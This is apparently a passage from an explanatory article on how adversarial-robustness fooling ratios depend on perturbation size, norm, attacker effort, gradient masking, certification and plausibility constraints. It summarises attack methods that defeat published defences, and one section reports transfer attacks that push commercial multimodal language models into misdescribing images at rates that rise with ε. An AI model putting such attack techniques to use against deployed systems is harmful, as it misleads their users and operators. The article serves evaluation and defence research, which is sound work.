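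*Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026) scores each curve by the fraction of a range of ε over which it lies below the others. (The study concerns random noise, which is a much weaker test than an attack.) This score doesn't require choosing a single ε, but it depends on the range chosen. For example, T's fooling ratio is lower than S's over about nine tenths of the range from 0 to 1, but over less than half of the range from 0 to 2.

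Another approach is to fix the ratio and report the size. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) gives median perturbation sizes for several norms. For a perfect attack, the median over correctly classified inputs is the size at which the fooling ratio reaches 50 per cent. This size is 2.03 for S and 1.50 for T. For the study's ℓ∞ attacks, the experimenters chose ε separately for each model so that the best attack left an accuracy of about 50 per cent. This is a sensible way to compare attacks, because they all look alike when ε is too small or too large. But the resulting accuracies are not a measure of the models, because the experimenters set them in advance.

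### Sizes in different norms

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. If every value changes by the full amount, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. The usual ℓ2 limit for these images is 0.5, less than a third of that.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits each permit perturbations that the other forbids, so the ℓ∞ test is not simply harsher. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5 allows an attack to change a single colour value by half its full range, which is 16 times what the ℓ∞ limit allows. A third norm, ℓ1, adds up the sizes of all the changes, and its customary limit on CIFAR-10 is 12. The perturbation that moves every value by 8/255 has an ℓ1 length of 96.

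Göpfert and colleagues set out what one norm implies about another. For any perturbation δ of d features,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖₂ ≤ d · ‖δ‖∞.

At the same ε, the worst-case fooling ratio is therefore at least as high under ℓ∞ as under ℓ2, and at least as high under ℓ2 as under ℓ1. They conclude that robustness in ℓ∞ is enough to show robustness in the other norms. That is correct for equal values of ε, but it helps little in practice because people use a much larger ε for ℓ2 than for ℓ∞. A network that resists every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 8/255, or 0.031, is guaranteed to resist ℓ2 perturbations only up to 0.031, a sixteenth of the customary ℓ2 limit.

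Fooling ratios at ℓ∞ limits also give only loose bounds on the ratio at an ℓ2 limit. On CIFAR-10 images, the fooling ratio at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 must lie between the ratios at ℓ∞ limits of 2.3/255 and 127.5/255. For most networks, nearly all of the rise in the fooling ratio would fall between those two ℓ∞ limits.

For a linear classifier the relation is exact. In the two-feature example from the first section, with weights 3 and 4, the point (1, 1) is 1 unit from the boundary in ℓ2, 0.71 in ℓ∞ and 1.25 in ℓ1. These distances are in the same proportion for every other input, so changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve.

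This rule doesn't hold for curved boundaries. Göpfert and colleagues placed points around a parabola so that each was exactly 1 unit from it in ℓ2. The ℓ2 curve jumps from 0 to 100 per cent at ε = 1, while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves climb in steps, because the distances in those norms vary from point to point. Two classifiers' curves can also cross in one norm but not in another, even if both classifiers are linear, because changing the norm stretches each curve by its own factor. Risse and colleagues show a pair whose curves cross in ℓ2 but not in ℓ∞.

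Measurements on trained networks confirm that the norm matters a great deal. These are robust accuracies that Scionis and colleagues report for three CIFAR-10 networks at the customary limits:

| Attacks used in training | ℓ1, limit 12 | ℓ2, limit 0.5 | ℓ∞, limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| ℓ2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| ℓ1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |

If the first network had a clean accuracy of 90 per cent, its fooling ratio would be 26 per cent under the ℓ∞ limit and 91 per cent under the ℓ1 limit.

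### Where the customary sizes came from

The usual justification for a limit is that people should still see the same thing in the altered image. Bastani and colleagues gave that reason in 2016 and used an ℓ∞ limit of 20 on the scale of 0 to 255, both for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The first study of universal perturbations, from the same year, allowed 10. By 2020 the field had settled on a few standard values. Risse and colleagues list 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST, and 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The denominator is 255 because computers store each colour value in 8 bits, which gives 256 levels, numbered 0 to 255. Risse and colleagues knew of no paper that gave reasons for the numerators.

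Benchmarks have since made the convention harder to abandon. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, ranks them at one fixed limit per norm, so a developer who wants a comparable score has to use the same limit. For ImageNet, Scionis and colleagues list reference values of 4/255 in ℓ∞, 3 in ℓ2 and 40 in ℓ1. The convention is also used for other kinds of image. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4/255 for its main experiments and repeats part of the work at 8/255, which it describes as common in natural-image benchmarks.

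Risse and colleagues suggest judging the size of a perturbation against the measured distances between images of different classes. In ℓ∞ distance, the closest pair of such images is 0.88 apart in MNIST, 0.27 in CIFAR-10 and 0.07 in a collection of German traffic signs. They treat these distances as the perturbation sizes at which any classifier must start to trade accuracy against robustness.

The conflict begins when ε reaches half the distance between the two images, because an image halfway between them is then within the limit of both, and no classifier can give it both labels. Half the distance is 0.44 for MNIST, 0.135 (about 34/255) for CIFAR-10 and 0.035 (about 9/255) for the traffic signs. A limit of 8/255 is therefore modest for CIFAR-10 but close to the point where perfect robustness becomes impossible for the traffic signs. A limit of 0.3, which is standard for MNIST, would be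 far past that point for the traffic signs.

At the top of the curve, a high ratio stops being evidence of a flaw in the classifier. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out that an attack with no limit should always reach 100 per cent, if only by turning the input into a real example of another class. The paper uses this as a check on the attack, because one that falls short of 100 per cent with no limit isn't working properly. (In the particle physics studies, measurement uncertainty supplies a unit for ε that does not depend on human eyesight.)

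### Measured curves

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested attacks that use a model's output scores but not its parameters, at ℓ∞ limits from 1/255 to 32/255. At 1/255, the best attack succeeded on 31 per cent of images. At 32/255, one attack succeeded on 79 per cent and all the others succeeded on every image, so a test at that limit could hardly have distinguished one attack from another.

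Zheng and colleagues also found that the curves of different attacks cross. Four transfer attacks designed to remove the features of the original class did worse than the others at small perturbation sizes and better at large ones. In one example, an ordinary attack with a limit of 0.01 caused a picture of a dam to be misclassified as the neighbouring class "groyne". The four attacks left it classified as a dam at that limit, but caused a misclassification at 0.04.

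A more recent curve comes from multimodal language models, which take images as well as text. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, computed perturbations on three openly available image encoders and tried the results on commercial models. The aim was to make a model describe one picture as if it were another. Averaged over GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 100 pairs of pictures, the success rates were:

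| ℓ∞ limit | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 4.0% | 28.3% | 60.0% | 80.0% |

The first doubling of the perturbation limit multiplies the fooling ratio by seven, the second roughly doubles it, and the third increases it by a third. The same attack on the same models could therefore look like a minor problem or a serious threat, depending on which limit a paper reported.

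These success rates are not strictly fooling ratios, because the models write captions instead of choosing a class. The model under attack describes both the altered picture and the target picture, and another model (GPT-4o) scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 counts as a success. The choice of cut-off affects the success rate about as much as ε does. In the larger test, with 1,000 pairs and a limit of 16/255, lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3 raised the average for the same three models from 57 to 85 per cent. Doubling the limit to 32/255 in the smaller test added 20 points.

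A curve based on similarity can also start above zero. At the looser cut-off, three older attacks succeed on at most 11 per cent of pairs for nearly every model that Yuan and colleagues tested, but on 54 to 68 per cent for one open model, Gemma 3 27B. The judge probably often rates Gemma's descriptions as similar to each other whether or not an attack has had any effect, since it seems unlikely that these attacks work so much better on that model alone.

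The same problem may explain an odd result in medical imaging. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks at five ℓ∞ limits from 2/255 to 32/255. For one family of networks, vision transformers, the correlation between success rate and the ℓ2 size of the perturbation was only 0.01. They take this as evidence that success rate is an inadequate measure of robustness.

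But the networks had learned from ImageNet photographs, and Curl and colleagues did not retrain them on the medical images. They also define success as the percentage of inputs that the network misclassifies after the attack, which is the error rate E, not the fooling ratio. A network that has never learned to distinguish skin lesions will misclassify most of them without any attack, so an attack can raise its error rate only a little. Running the same networks at ε = 0 would show how much of the reported success the attacks caused.

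## How much depends on the attacker's effort and knowledge?

Two evaluators can test the same classifier on the same inputs at the same ε and report very different fooling ratios. A failed attack doesn't prove that an input is safe, so the measured ratio is only a lower bound on the worst-case fooling ratio, which a perfect attack would reach.

More searching can raise this bound but never lower it, as long as the evaluator counts every input that any attack has flipped. Suppose one attack flips 30 of 100 correctly classified inputs, another flips 35, and 20 of those inputs are flipped by both. The lower bound is then 45 per cent, because the two attacks together flip 45 different inputs. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend combining attacks in this way, image by image, instead of reporting only the strongest one.

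### Random noise

The attack that needs the least effort and knowledge is adding random noise. In the earlier linear example with 784 pixels, if all the weights have size 3.5, moving every pixel by ε in its most damaging direction changes the score difference by 2,744ε. If each pixel instead moves up or down by ε at random, most of the changes cancel and the typical total is √784 × 3.5ε, or 98ε. Random noise is therefore 28 times weaker here, and this factor grows with the square root of the number of features. It reaches 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values.

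Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, give a fooling rate of 8 to 10 per cent for a random perturbation, though they don't state which of their three datasets this covers. Their own attack, which adds one fixed pattern to all images of a class, scores 34 to 51 per cent on ImageNet networks. On one of these networks, VGG-16, the pattern scores 46 per cent, while a perturbation computed separately for each image scores 99.4 per cent at the same ε of 10/255. (These are label-change rates.)

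The error rate under noise can still be used to estimate how close the decision boundary is. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ on every value, and the boundary is flat and lies at distance d. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and that part is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so the noise causes an error with probability Φ(−d/σ). If this probability is 1 per cent, d is 2.33σ. Typical noise on the 224-by-224 image has an ℓ2 length of about 388σ, so a perturbation pointing straight at the boundary would change the class even if it were less than a hundredth as long as the noise.

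This calculation assumes that the boundary is flat. If the boundary were a sphere around the image with a radius of 389.6σ, noise would still cross it about 1 per cent of the time, because the lengths of noise vectors cluster tightly around 388σ. But no perturbation shorter than 389.6σ would change the class of the clean image. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a weaker result for boundaries of any shape. If noise causes errors 1 per cent of the time, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 2.33σ of an error, but the clean image may be farther away.

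Real boundaries are somewhere in between. Gupta and colleagues sampled points on 81 boundaries between pairs of digit classes in an MNIST network and fitted a flat surface to each. The surface fitted well (a predicted R² of at least 0.9) for 38 of them, but it fitted none of the boundaries that well in an adversarially trained network. The 2.33σ estimate is therefore more believable for ordinary networks than for defended ones.

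### Steps, step size and restarts

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest record of how much an attacker's effort matters. One defence they tested combines several CIFAR-10 networks trained to give diverse predictions. Its developers had reported 48.4 per cent accuracy under attack at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues kept the networks and the limit and changed only the attack, one setting after another. The last column of the table converts accuracy to a fooling ratio, assuming that clean accuracy was 90 per cent.

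| Attack, with each change added to the last | Accuracy left | Fooling ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 10 steps of ε/10 | 48.4% | 46% |
| Step size tripled | 26% | 71% |
| 50 steps | 20% | 78% |
| 250 steps | 10% | 89% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% | 92% |
| A different kind of attack on the remaining images | 5% | 94% |
| That attack repeated a few times | 0% | 100% |

The original settings, ten steps of ε/10, were too restrictive for projected gradient descent. Those steps can move a pixel value by at most ε in total, but the attack starts at a random point between −ε and +ε from the original value, so it often couldn't reach the far side of the permitted range. This may explain why projected gradient descent unexpectedly did worse in the original results than a nearly identical attack that starts from the unaltered image.

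Adding steps beyond 250 made no difference, but restarts and a second kind of attack fooled the network on the remaining images. The second attack starts from a distant image that the network already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. A plateau shows that one search has stopped improving, but a different search may still succeed.

### The loss function

An attack that climbs the wrong loss can fail however many steps it takes. Write z for a network's raw scores, p for the same scores after softmax, and y for the correct class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

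∇ₓCE = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ p_i ∇ₓz_i,

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. When p_y is almost 1, every p_i in the sum is almost 0 and the whole gradient nearly vanishes.

Suppose a network gives three classes raw scores of 10, 8 and 5. Softmax turns the highest into 0.88, which leaves a usable gradient. Multiplying all the network's raw scores by 100 changes no predictions or boundary distances, but softmax now gives the second class about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient is exactly zero, so the attack has no direction to follow.

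Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, replace cross-entropy with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio (DLR; logits are the raw scores):

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) ÷ (highest score − third-highest score).

In the example, this is −(10 − 8) ÷ (10 − 5) = −0.4, and multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves it at −0.4. It becomes positive only when the network misclassifies the input.

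The choice of loss made a large difference for one defended CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.3 per cent. Increasing the cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy to 79.7 per cent, a fooling ratio of 2.0 per cent. Increasing a targeted version of the DLR loss reduced it to 41.2 per cent, a fooling ratio of 49.4 per cent. The DLR attack also had nine attempts per image, one for each wrong class, so the loss wasn't the only difference between the attacks. But the extra attempts can't be the main reason for the gap, because Croce and Hein found that dividing this network's scores by a constant made an attack on the cross-entropy loss far more effective.

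### Gradient masking

This is a case of gradient masking, in which perturbations that fool the network exist but its gradients don't lead an attack to them. The inputs are just as close to the boundary as before. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, all presented as resistant to white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and the other partly.

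One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the encoding unchanged, so the gradient is zero or undefined. Athalye and colleagues ran the network as normal but computed the gradient using a smooth function that roughly matched the encoding's steps. Accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 fell from a reported 50 per cent to zero. When the developers combined the encoding with adversarial training, they reported 80 per cent accuracy, which the new attack cut to 30 per cent. Adversarial training alone gives about 50 per cent, so adding the encoding had made the network easier to fool.

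Randomness can mask gradients too. A defence that randomly resizes and pads each image has a slightly different gradient every time, and its developers thought an attack covering all the variations would be computationally impossible. Averaging the gradient over random draws reduced accuracy from 32.8 per cent to zero. A randomised classifier may also give different answers to the same altered image, so the evaluator has to decide what counts as being fooled. Athalye and colleagues counted this attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

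The two defences that didn't mask gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues were unable to reduce their claimed accuracy.

Evaluators can often detect gradient masking from their own results. A single-step attack may beat one with many steps, or random sampling may find adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack missed. The fooling ratio may stop rising as ε grows, or stay below 100 per cent even when ε has no limit. With thermometer encoding, the sign was that a transfer attack reduced accuracy to 67 per cent, while the developers' white-box attack had reduced it only to 80 per cent. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can always ignore that knowledge, so the white-box attack should have done at least as well.

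By 2020, nearly every new defence had been tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defence. Tramèr and colleagues took 13 such defences from leading conferences and got past all of them. One, called k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs survive, so the gradient at one point does not predict how the model behaves at nearby points. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope from 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of each image, and accuracy fell from a reported 50 per cent to 0.16 per cent. The accuracy of another defence, based on error-correcting codes, fell from 57 per cent to under 5 per cent. Its implementation passed the scores through an unnecessary series of logarithms and exponentials, which made the gradients numerically unstable.

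Not every accuracy fell to zero. With a defence that blends each image with others before classifying it, accuracy fell from about 57 per cent to 43.9 per cent. The same adversarially trained network had scored 42.5 per cent without the blending, so the blending had added almost nothing to the network's own resistance.

Gradient masking can also occur in undefended networks. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. Standard white-box attacks on three convolutional networks failed for some images even with no limit on the perturbation, because numerical errors had made the gradients zero. The DLR loss needs a third-highest score, which a two-class network doesn't have, so Mahmood and colleagues adapted it to two classes, and the attacks began to work. Classifiers that separate signal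 from background in particle physics also have two classes and usually no defence, so a low fooling ratio there is also worth checking for gradient masking.

### Attacks without gradients

Zheng and colleagues divide attacks that query the model into score-based attacks, which use the output scores, and decision-based attacks, which use only the predicted class. Both kinds need more queries to change the prediction for inputs far from the decision boundary, so a tight query limit lowers the measured fooling ratio mostly by making attacks fail on those inputs.

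An attacker with less information about a model doesn't always find fewer adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues note that decision-based attacks can match gradient-based ones if they run long enough, and can do better when a defence masks its gradients. Transfer attacks are weaker, since two networks with the same architecture but different random starting parameters can differ greatly internally. Even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half of the time, so a low fooling ratio under one is poor evidence of robustness. This caveat applies to the particle physics ratios that come from transferred perturbations.

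### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that evaluators would no longer have to tune attacks by hand. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as fooled if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss is projected gradient descent with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress stalls, and goes back to the best point so far each time it does. It takes 100 steps.
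- Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss uses the same method but aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, again trying nine target classes.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

The components can give very different fooling ratios, as these figures calculated from Croce and Hein's accuracies show. The second network is the one from the loss function example. The ℓ∞ limits are about 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST.

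| Network | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training with extra data | 31.2% | 33.6% | 33.0% | 25.7% | 33.6% |
| CIFAR-10, very large scores | 2.0% | 49.4% | 49.9% | 41.0% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 49.6% | 59.2% | 0.0% | 74.2% | 76.7% |
| MNIST, trained for certification | 3.1% | 3.6% | 1.6% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

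On the adversarially trained network, the three gradient-based attacks flip nearly the same share of images and Square Attack flips fewer, as we would expect without gradient masking. With k-winners-take-all, the order reverses. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, flips three quarters of the images, while FAB flips none.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models, and for 48 of them it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper. It was lower by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 points for eight. They offer AutoAttack as a minimum test, not the strongest possible attack, and results for the k-winners-take-all defence support their caution. AutoAttack left one network with this defence at 18.5 per cent accuracy, whereas an attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for the defence left a different network at 0.16 per cent. Tramèr and colleagues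 argue that adaptive attacks can't be automated. The RobustBench leaderboard partly allows for this by listing the best known accuracy for each defence beside the AutoAttack result, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

AutoAttack is still commonly used to test defences. A 2025 review of attacks on automated driving, *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)*, calls this an "unwritten rule", and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as RobustBench's standard tool. However, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of many properties of image classifiers, uses weaker attacks because AutoAttack pushes nearly all networks without adversarial training below 10 per cent accuracy, leaving little to compare. Weaker attacks are a reasonable way to rank undefended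 networks, but the fooling ratios they produce are further from the worst case.

Another complaint is that full attacks take a lot of computation. *Auto-ART* (2026) proposes a quick screening for gradient masking before the full attack. Its robustness score, which takes little computation, ranks models in much the same order as AutoAttack (a Kendall correlation of 0.82, where 1 means identical order), and the screening is about 30 times faster. Such a score can help researchers decide which models to test properly, but it can't replace the measured ratio because it doesn't establish which inputs can be flipped.

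### How close do attacks come to the best known result?

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested attacks rather than models. They ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, allowing each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For every image, they recorded the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found. These perturbations give the best known robust accuracy curve for each network.

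An attack's score, called its optimality, compares its own curve with the best known one:

optimality = (B − area under the attack's curve) ÷ (B − area under the best known curve).

Here B is the area under the curve of an attack that never succeeds, which is the clean accuracy multiplied by the perturbation size at which the best known curve reaches zero. Suppose clean accuracy is 0.9 and the best known curve reaches zero at ε = 1, so B is 0.9. If the area is 0.30 under the best known curve and 0.45 under the attack's curve, the attack's optimality is (0.9 − 0.45) ÷ (0.9 − 0.30), or 75 per cent.

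No attack's score averaged 100 per cent over the networks in any norm, so each attack missed perturbations that another found. The targeted version of Auto-PGD had the best score among ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, at 97.6 per cent. DeepFool scored only 41 per cent under ℓ2 in one software library and 32 per cent in another, so the robustness curve from a single DeepFool run may be far from the true one.

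Different implementations of the same attack can also score very differently. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original version of Auto-PGD scored 90.9 per cent, while the version in ART, a widely used library, scored about 26 per cent. ART used five random starts by default instead of one, and the extra starts used up the allowed passes before the attack could try smaller perturbations. Restarts helped Tramèr and colleagues because they did not limit the number of passes. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, one version of Auto-PGD scored 97 per cent with the DLR loss and another scored 39 per cent with cross-entropy. *Evaluating the Evaluators* concludes that nobody should rely on an off-the-shelf attack without checking the implementation.

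An optimality of 100 per cent would mean only that an attack matched the best in the benchmark. If all 102 implementations missed the same perturbation, the score wouldn't reflect it.

### Certification and the upper bound

To put an upper bound on the worst-case fooling ratio, an evaluator has to prove that no permitted perturbation flips an input. This is easy for a linear classifier. In the two-feature example from the first section, no perturbation of the point (1, 1) within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5 can bring the score difference up to zero, so the point is safe from every attack within that limit, including any not yet invented.

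For a deep network, a simple method starts by letting each feature lie anywhere within ε of its original value. From those ranges, it calculates the range of possible values in the first layer, then the second, and so on. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other class, the method certifies the input.

The ranges are often wider than they need to be. Suppose two units in a layer both equal x, and x can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Their difference is always zero, but subtracting one range from the other gives −0.2 to 0.2. Such slack builds up from layer to layer, so the method can fail to certify an input that no perturbation could flip. The uncertified share of correctly classified inputs is therefore an upper bound. If A is clean accuracy, R is robust accuracy under attack, and C is the share of all inputs that are both correctly classified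 and certified, then

1 − R/A ≤ worst-case fooling ratio ≤ 1 − C/A.

The two bounds are close only if the proofs are tight, which usually requires training the network to be certifiable. Croce and Hein noted in 2020 that such networks couldn't yet compete with adversarially trained ones on CIFAR-10 at large perturbation sizes.

For one MNIST network, the worst-case fooling ratio is known to within a percentage point. The network, the last in the AutoAttack table, classified 9,838 of 10,000 test digits correctly. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, AutoAttack made it misclassify 442 of those digits, and its developers had proved that no attack within that limit could change the result for another 9,332. That leaves 64 digits undecided, so the worst-case fooling ratio is between 4.5 per cent (442 ÷ 9,838) and 5.1 per cent (506 ÷ 9,838). The developers' own attack had left an accuracy of 96.38 per cent,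 or a fooling ratio of 2.0 per cent, which is less than half the true value.

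## What happens when altered inputs must look plausible?

All the limits so far have been norms, which treat a change of a given size the same way regardless of which feature changes. That works fairly well for pixels, but in a loan application a norm would let an attack make the applicant's age negative. An evaluator who wants plausible inputs has to add other constraints, and the fooling ratio depends heavily on which ones the evaluator chooses.

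### Constraints on each input

The simplest constraint is a valid range for every feature. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, attacked networks trained on four sets of credit records and kept each feature between its lowest and highest values in the data. They also reasoned that a loan officer would check an applicant's income more closely than the number of pets, so their attack, LowProFool, penalises changes to features that correlate strongly with the decision. It changed the predicted class of about 95 per cent of records on three datasets and 86 per cent on the fourth, compared with nearly 100 per cent for DeepFool. Its perturbations were 1.7 times as long as DeepFool's by the ordinary ℓ2 norm, but shorter when weighted by feature importance.

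An altered input can keep every feature within its valid range and still break the relations between features. If a record lists a borrower's debt, income and debt-to-income ratio, changing only one of them makes the record inconsistent. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, write such rules as g(x) ≤ b, where each part of g is a formula in the features and b holds the limits. They count an attack as successful only if the network misclassifies the altered input and every rule still holds.

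The tests used five datasets, covering loans, network traffic, medical devices and two water plants. Projected gradient descent, which ignores the rules that make an input plausible, succeeded on between 0 and 32.8 per cent of inputs, depending on the dataset. An attack that penalises broken rules as it searches succeeded on between 25.6 and 97.8 per cent at the same ℓ2 limit. On the loans data, the two attacks succeeded on 0 and 45.2 per cent of inputs respectively, so the zero was due to an unsuitable attack rather than a safe network.

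Search effort affects the fooling ratio under these rules too. Nishad and colleagues also ran a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered inputs and makes new ones from the best. It succeeded on 19.4 per cent of loans at first, and on 69.4 per cent with ten times the population and about twice as many rounds. Their own attack reached only 56.6 per cent with the same number of rounds.

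For each of the two water plants, the plausibility rule used a weighted sum of sensor readings, learned from the data, that stays near zero in normal operation. At one plant, this sum averaged 0.01 for normal readings and 0.23 for anomalous ones. Altered readings had to keep the sum below its normal mean plus one standard deviation. But one rule covered a whole plant, so readings could satisfy it and still be physically impossible.

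### Constraints on a whole dataset

Particle physicists usually check datasets instead of single events. They compare each feature's histogram in real and simulated data, and sometimes the correlations between pairs of features. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in High Energy Physics*, Saala cites the reliance on single-feature histograms as the motive for a new type of attack. An alteration that leaves every marginal distribution unchanged will pass a histogram comparison, however much individual events have changed.

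Suppose a dataset has four events with two features each: (1, 1), (2, 2), (8, 8) and (9, 9). Reversing the order of the second feature gives (1, 9), (2, 8), (8, 2) and (9, 1). Each feature still takes the values 1, 2, 8 and 9 once, so both histograms are unchanged. But the second feature of the first event changes from 1 to 9, and the correlation between the features changes from +1 to −1.

Requiring unchanged correlations would rule out this alteration, but not a more drastic one. Suppose an attack swaps all the feature values of an event that the classifier labels as signal with those of an event that it labels as background. After any number of swaps, the dataset contains the same rows as before, so no statistic of the whole dataset can change. But if the classifier puts half of the events in each class, the swaps can change every prediction. If it labels 30 per cent as signal, they can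 change 60 per cent of predictions. A constraint on the pooled dataset therefore puts almost no limit on the worst case, even for an excellent classifier. Checking signal and background separately would prevent this.

### The Random Distribution Shuffle Attack

In 2025, Flek and colleagues designed an attack to keep the marginal distributions and break the correlations. It works as follows:

1. Make a fine histogram of each feature over the whole dataset.
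2. For each event, pick a set number of features at random.
3. Replace each of these with a random draw from its histogram, so that common values come up more often than rare ones.
4. Run the classifier on the result. If the predicted class has changed, keep the altered event and stop.
5. Otherwise, draw new values for the same features, up to 100 times in all. If no draw works, the attack has failed on that event.

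The attack needs only the predicted class, not gradients. Flek and colleagues tried it on six tasks, leaving out features with only a few possible values.

| Task | Input features | Features shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Higgs bosons that decay invisibly, or background | 8 | 1 to 8 |
| Jets from top-quark pairs or W-boson pairs | 87 | 10 to 87 |
| Rain tomorrow in Australia | 21 | 1 to 9 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 1 to 560 |
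| Human activity, from phone sensors | 561 | 1 to 548 |
| Death in intensive care | 153 | 1 to 33 |

The fooling ratio rose with the number of shuffled features on all six tasks. A good classifier should show some of this rise. Once the attack has redrawn every feature, only the label remains from the original event, and there is no reason for the classifier to keep giving the old answer.

The repeated tries also raise the ratio. Suppose a two-class classifier labels 95 per cent of fully shuffled events as background. For an event that started as background, the chance that at least one of 100 draws is labelled signal is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. The ratio is then almost certain to be near 100 per cent, so it doesn't measure how close the original events were to the decision boundary.

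With fewer shuffled features, the old label can still be reasonable. A 2025 competition asked for a jet classifier that would withstand this attack, and the winning entry appears in Stefanopoulos and Voskou (2025), *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Model Robustness Competition 1st Prize Solution*. They trained it on 15 million shuffled events, each with 5 or 10 of its 87 features redrawn and its original label kept. On hidden test sets, it got 88 per cent of clean events and about 72 per cent of shuffled events right. Guessing would give about 50 per cent if the classes were equally common, so the shuffled events still contained a good deal of information about their original class. (The organisers had generated them against a different network, so this was a transfer attack.)

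Saala compared the shuffle attack with projected gradient descent on a jet classifier. A χ² test, the standard way to compare two histograms, always detected the changes made by projected gradient descent. But those runs allowed large changes, and gradient attacks can succeed with much smaller ones. *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Adversarial Attack Competition 1st Prize Solution* (Stefanopoulos and Voskou, 2025) describes the winning entry in the same competition's attack contest, which made each perturbation as small as possible without considering the histograms. It fooled a similar network on all 5,000 test events, and its changes to the 87 features added up to an average of 0.0012 per event. Changes that small would probably leave the histograms looking the same.

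### CONSERVAttack

The attack that Bechtle and colleagues introduced in 2026, CONSERVAttack, tries to preserve the correlations as well as the marginal distributions. For each feature of each event, the gradient gives the direction that raises the classifier's loss. The attack lists possible changes of different sizes in that direction, calculates how each would affect the statistics of the whole dataset, and makes the change with the lowest value of

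ℒ = α·D_JS + β·Δ_F.

D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much the histograms have changed:

D_JS = √[ (D(p‖m) + D(q‖m)) ÷ 2 ].

Here p and q are the shares of events in each bin before and after the attack, and m is the average of the two. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖m) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ). Identical histograms have a distance of 0. If two bins each hold 50 per cent of the events and the attack changes the shares to 60 and 40 per cent, D_JS is 0.071. The attack averages D_JS over all features.

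Δ_F measures the change in the correlations:

Δ_F = ‖C_adv − C_clean‖_F ÷ ‖C_clean‖_F.

C_clean and C_adv are the tables of correlations between every pair of features before and after the attack. The Frobenius norm, ‖·‖_F, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If there are two features and their correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.3, Δ_F is 0.28 ÷ 1.58, or 0.18.

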